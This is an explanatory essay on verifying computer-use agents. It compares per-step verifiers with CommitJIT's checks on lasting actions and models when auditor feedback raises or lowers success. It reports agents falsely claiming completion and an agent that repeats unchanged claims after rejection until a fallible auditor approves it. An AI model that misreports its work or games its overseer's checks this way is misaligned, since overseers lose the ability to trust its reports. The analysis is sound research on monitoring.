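A verifier that checks more often has more chances to reject correct work. In *Adaptive Multimodal Agents-Based Framework for Automatic Workflow Execution*, Cifani, Bernardi and Cimitile (2026) had a verifier check every action an agent proposed on a phone before the agent carried it out. If the verifier rejected an action, for instance because the agent proposed typing before activating the search bar, the agent revised its plan and proposed another action, up to four times per step.

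On 100 tasks that each involved several apps, the verifier lowered the action-matching score from 60.17% to 53.65%. This score is the share of steps on which the agent's action matched a reference action. It can penalise a valid alternative, so part of the drop may reflect different choices rather than worse ones. The success rate was 1% with and without the verifier, so it can't be used to judge the verifier's effect. But when Cifani and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand, they attributed 14% of the failures to the verifier rejecting correct actions.

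That verifier judged single actions, so its results don't show how test-time auditing would perform. They do show why the number of checks matters. *Screenshots Are Not State* gives a simple rule. If a verifier wrongly rejects a correct step with probability *e*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − e)^T.

With *e* = 0.05 and *T* = 25, this is 72%, so a verifier that is right about 95% of correct steps will interrupt most correct runs of that length. If a rejection ends the run, 72% of correct runs are lost. If the agent only has to reconsider, it faces an average of 1.25 unnecessary objections per run, many of which may be harmless. Mistakes also tend to cluster, for example when an unfamiliar colour scheme causes errors throughout a run. More runs then have no false rejections, while others have many.

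Lee and Choi saw a similar effect without a verifier. When they sampled alternative actions at every step instead of only at risky moments, false completion claims fell from 97 to 44. But runs that reached the step limit rose from 135 to 239, and the success rate dropped from 35.3% to 23.5%.

### Few checks and at most two repairs

In *Screenshots Are Not State*, Abrich addresses this problem with CommitJIT, a tool that checks only the steps that change something lasting, such as submitting a form or sending a message. A typical office task has one to three of these among its 15 to 60 steps. With three checks and the same 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 14%.

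After such a step, CommitJIT compares the screen or the saved record with what the task required. If they differ, it sends the agent the exact difference, such as an expected amount of $500 where the record has $50. The agent can attempt at most two repairs. If the result is still wrong, the system stops and asks a person.

Abrich compared two verifiers on 120 desktop runs by Claude Opus 4.5, of which 63 had succeeded. A vision-language model that checked every step rejected all 63 successful runs. After calibration, a small visual verifier that checked only the lasting changes rejected 17.5% to 19.0% of them, but it caught only 26% to 28% of the failed runs.

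CommitJIT's results also show that preventing false claims is easier than getting work finished:

| Tasks | Runs | Completed without CommitJIT | Completed with it | False claims without it | False claims with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital administration, two models | 52 | 20 | 23 | 32 | 1 |
| Business management software | 16 | 11 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Hospital administration, full set, no clinic rules supplied | 135 | 9 | 7 | 44 | 24 |

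The number of completed runs rose by three in the first row and two in the second, and fell by two in the third. None of these changes is large enough to rule out chance. The drop in false claims is much clearer on the hospital tasks, but in the first row CommitJIT referred 45 of the 52 runs to a person, including 17 that the agent had completed correctly.

Test-time auditing also checks rarely, because it waits for a completion claim, but every rejection leads to another claim and another check. If the auditor approves a failed run 20% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, an agent that changes nothing and keeps claiming completion gets approved within three attempts 49% of the time and within five attempts 67% of the time. Lee and Choi's agent behaved much like this, usually repeating its claim after a rejection. If the auditor instead repeats its mistakes, an agent whose correct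 work is wrongly rejected can never get approval and continues until it runs out of steps. A limit on repairs prevents both outcomes, provided that a person takes over at the end.

### When feedback helps and when it hurts

A small model of one round of auditing shows what the result depends on. Suppose the agent has claimed completion on every run, and let

- *p* be the share of runs that really succeeded,
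- *a* the verifier's false approval rate,
- *b* its false rejection rate,
- *r* the chance that the agent repairs a failed run after a rejection,
- *d* the chance that it spoils a finished run after a rejection.

The success rate after feedback is then

new success = p − p·b·d + (1 − p)·(1 − a)·r.

The second term is the finished work that the verifier wrongly rejects and the agent then spoils. The third is the failed work that the verifier rightly rejects and the agent then repairs. Here are four cases with invented values, all with *a* = 0.2, *r* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.2:

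| Initial success *p* | False rejections *b* | Spoiled | Repaired | New success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.378 |
| 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.084 | 0.366 |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.894 |
| 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.012 | 0.858 |

The weak agent gains about 7 or 8 points with either verifier. The strong agent loses with both, because it has few failures to repair and much finished work to spoil. Feedback helps only if the initial success rate is below

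p* = (1 − a)·r / [(1 − a)·r + b·d].

With these values, the break-even point is 86% when the verifier rejects a tenth of the finished work and 67% when it rejects three-tenths.

Current agents are close to these levels. In the tests by Andrade and colleagues, GPT-5 approved 22% of the failures and rejected 14% of the successes. If *r* and *d* keep their invented values, those rates put the break-even point at 81%. The agent that Kumar and colleagues ran on OSWorld had already solved 80% of the tasks, so by this estimate feedback from such a verifier would have added almost nothing to its success rate. The Universal Verifier rejected nearly a third of the successes in its development set, so its error rates there would put the break-even point at only 70%.

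The chance that the agent repairs a caught failure matters as much as the verifier's accuracy, and 0.15 may be too high an estimate. If the auditor in Gym-Anything caught 80% of the failures and turned no successes into failures, a rise from 11.5% to 14.0% would mean that the agent repaired only 3.5% of the failures the auditor caught. That figure assumes the auditor reviewed every failed run. If it reviewed only the runs that stopped early, of which there were at least 47, the estimate rises to at most 13%.

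There is even less evidence about spoiled work. When Pan and colleagues' agents started a finished task over, *d* was close to 1. With that value and the other numbers from the first case, the break-even point falls to 55%. Continuing from the current state should be safer, but it can still do harm. Kodandaram and colleagues describe an agent that had created the new Excel sheet a user wanted but didn't recognise that it was finished, so it kept activating the same control and added more sheets. A wrong objection could make an agent that had stopped correctly do the same.

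The five values also depend on one another. Andrade and colleagues found that a verifier missed more failures when the agent was stronger than the verifier, so *a* probably rises with *p*. A strong agent's failures may also be harder to repair, since it has already dealt with the easy ones. Both effects would make feedback less useful for strong agents than the formula suggests. But a strong agent that receives a wrong objection can open the Board folder, see that the PDF is there and claim completion again without changing anything.
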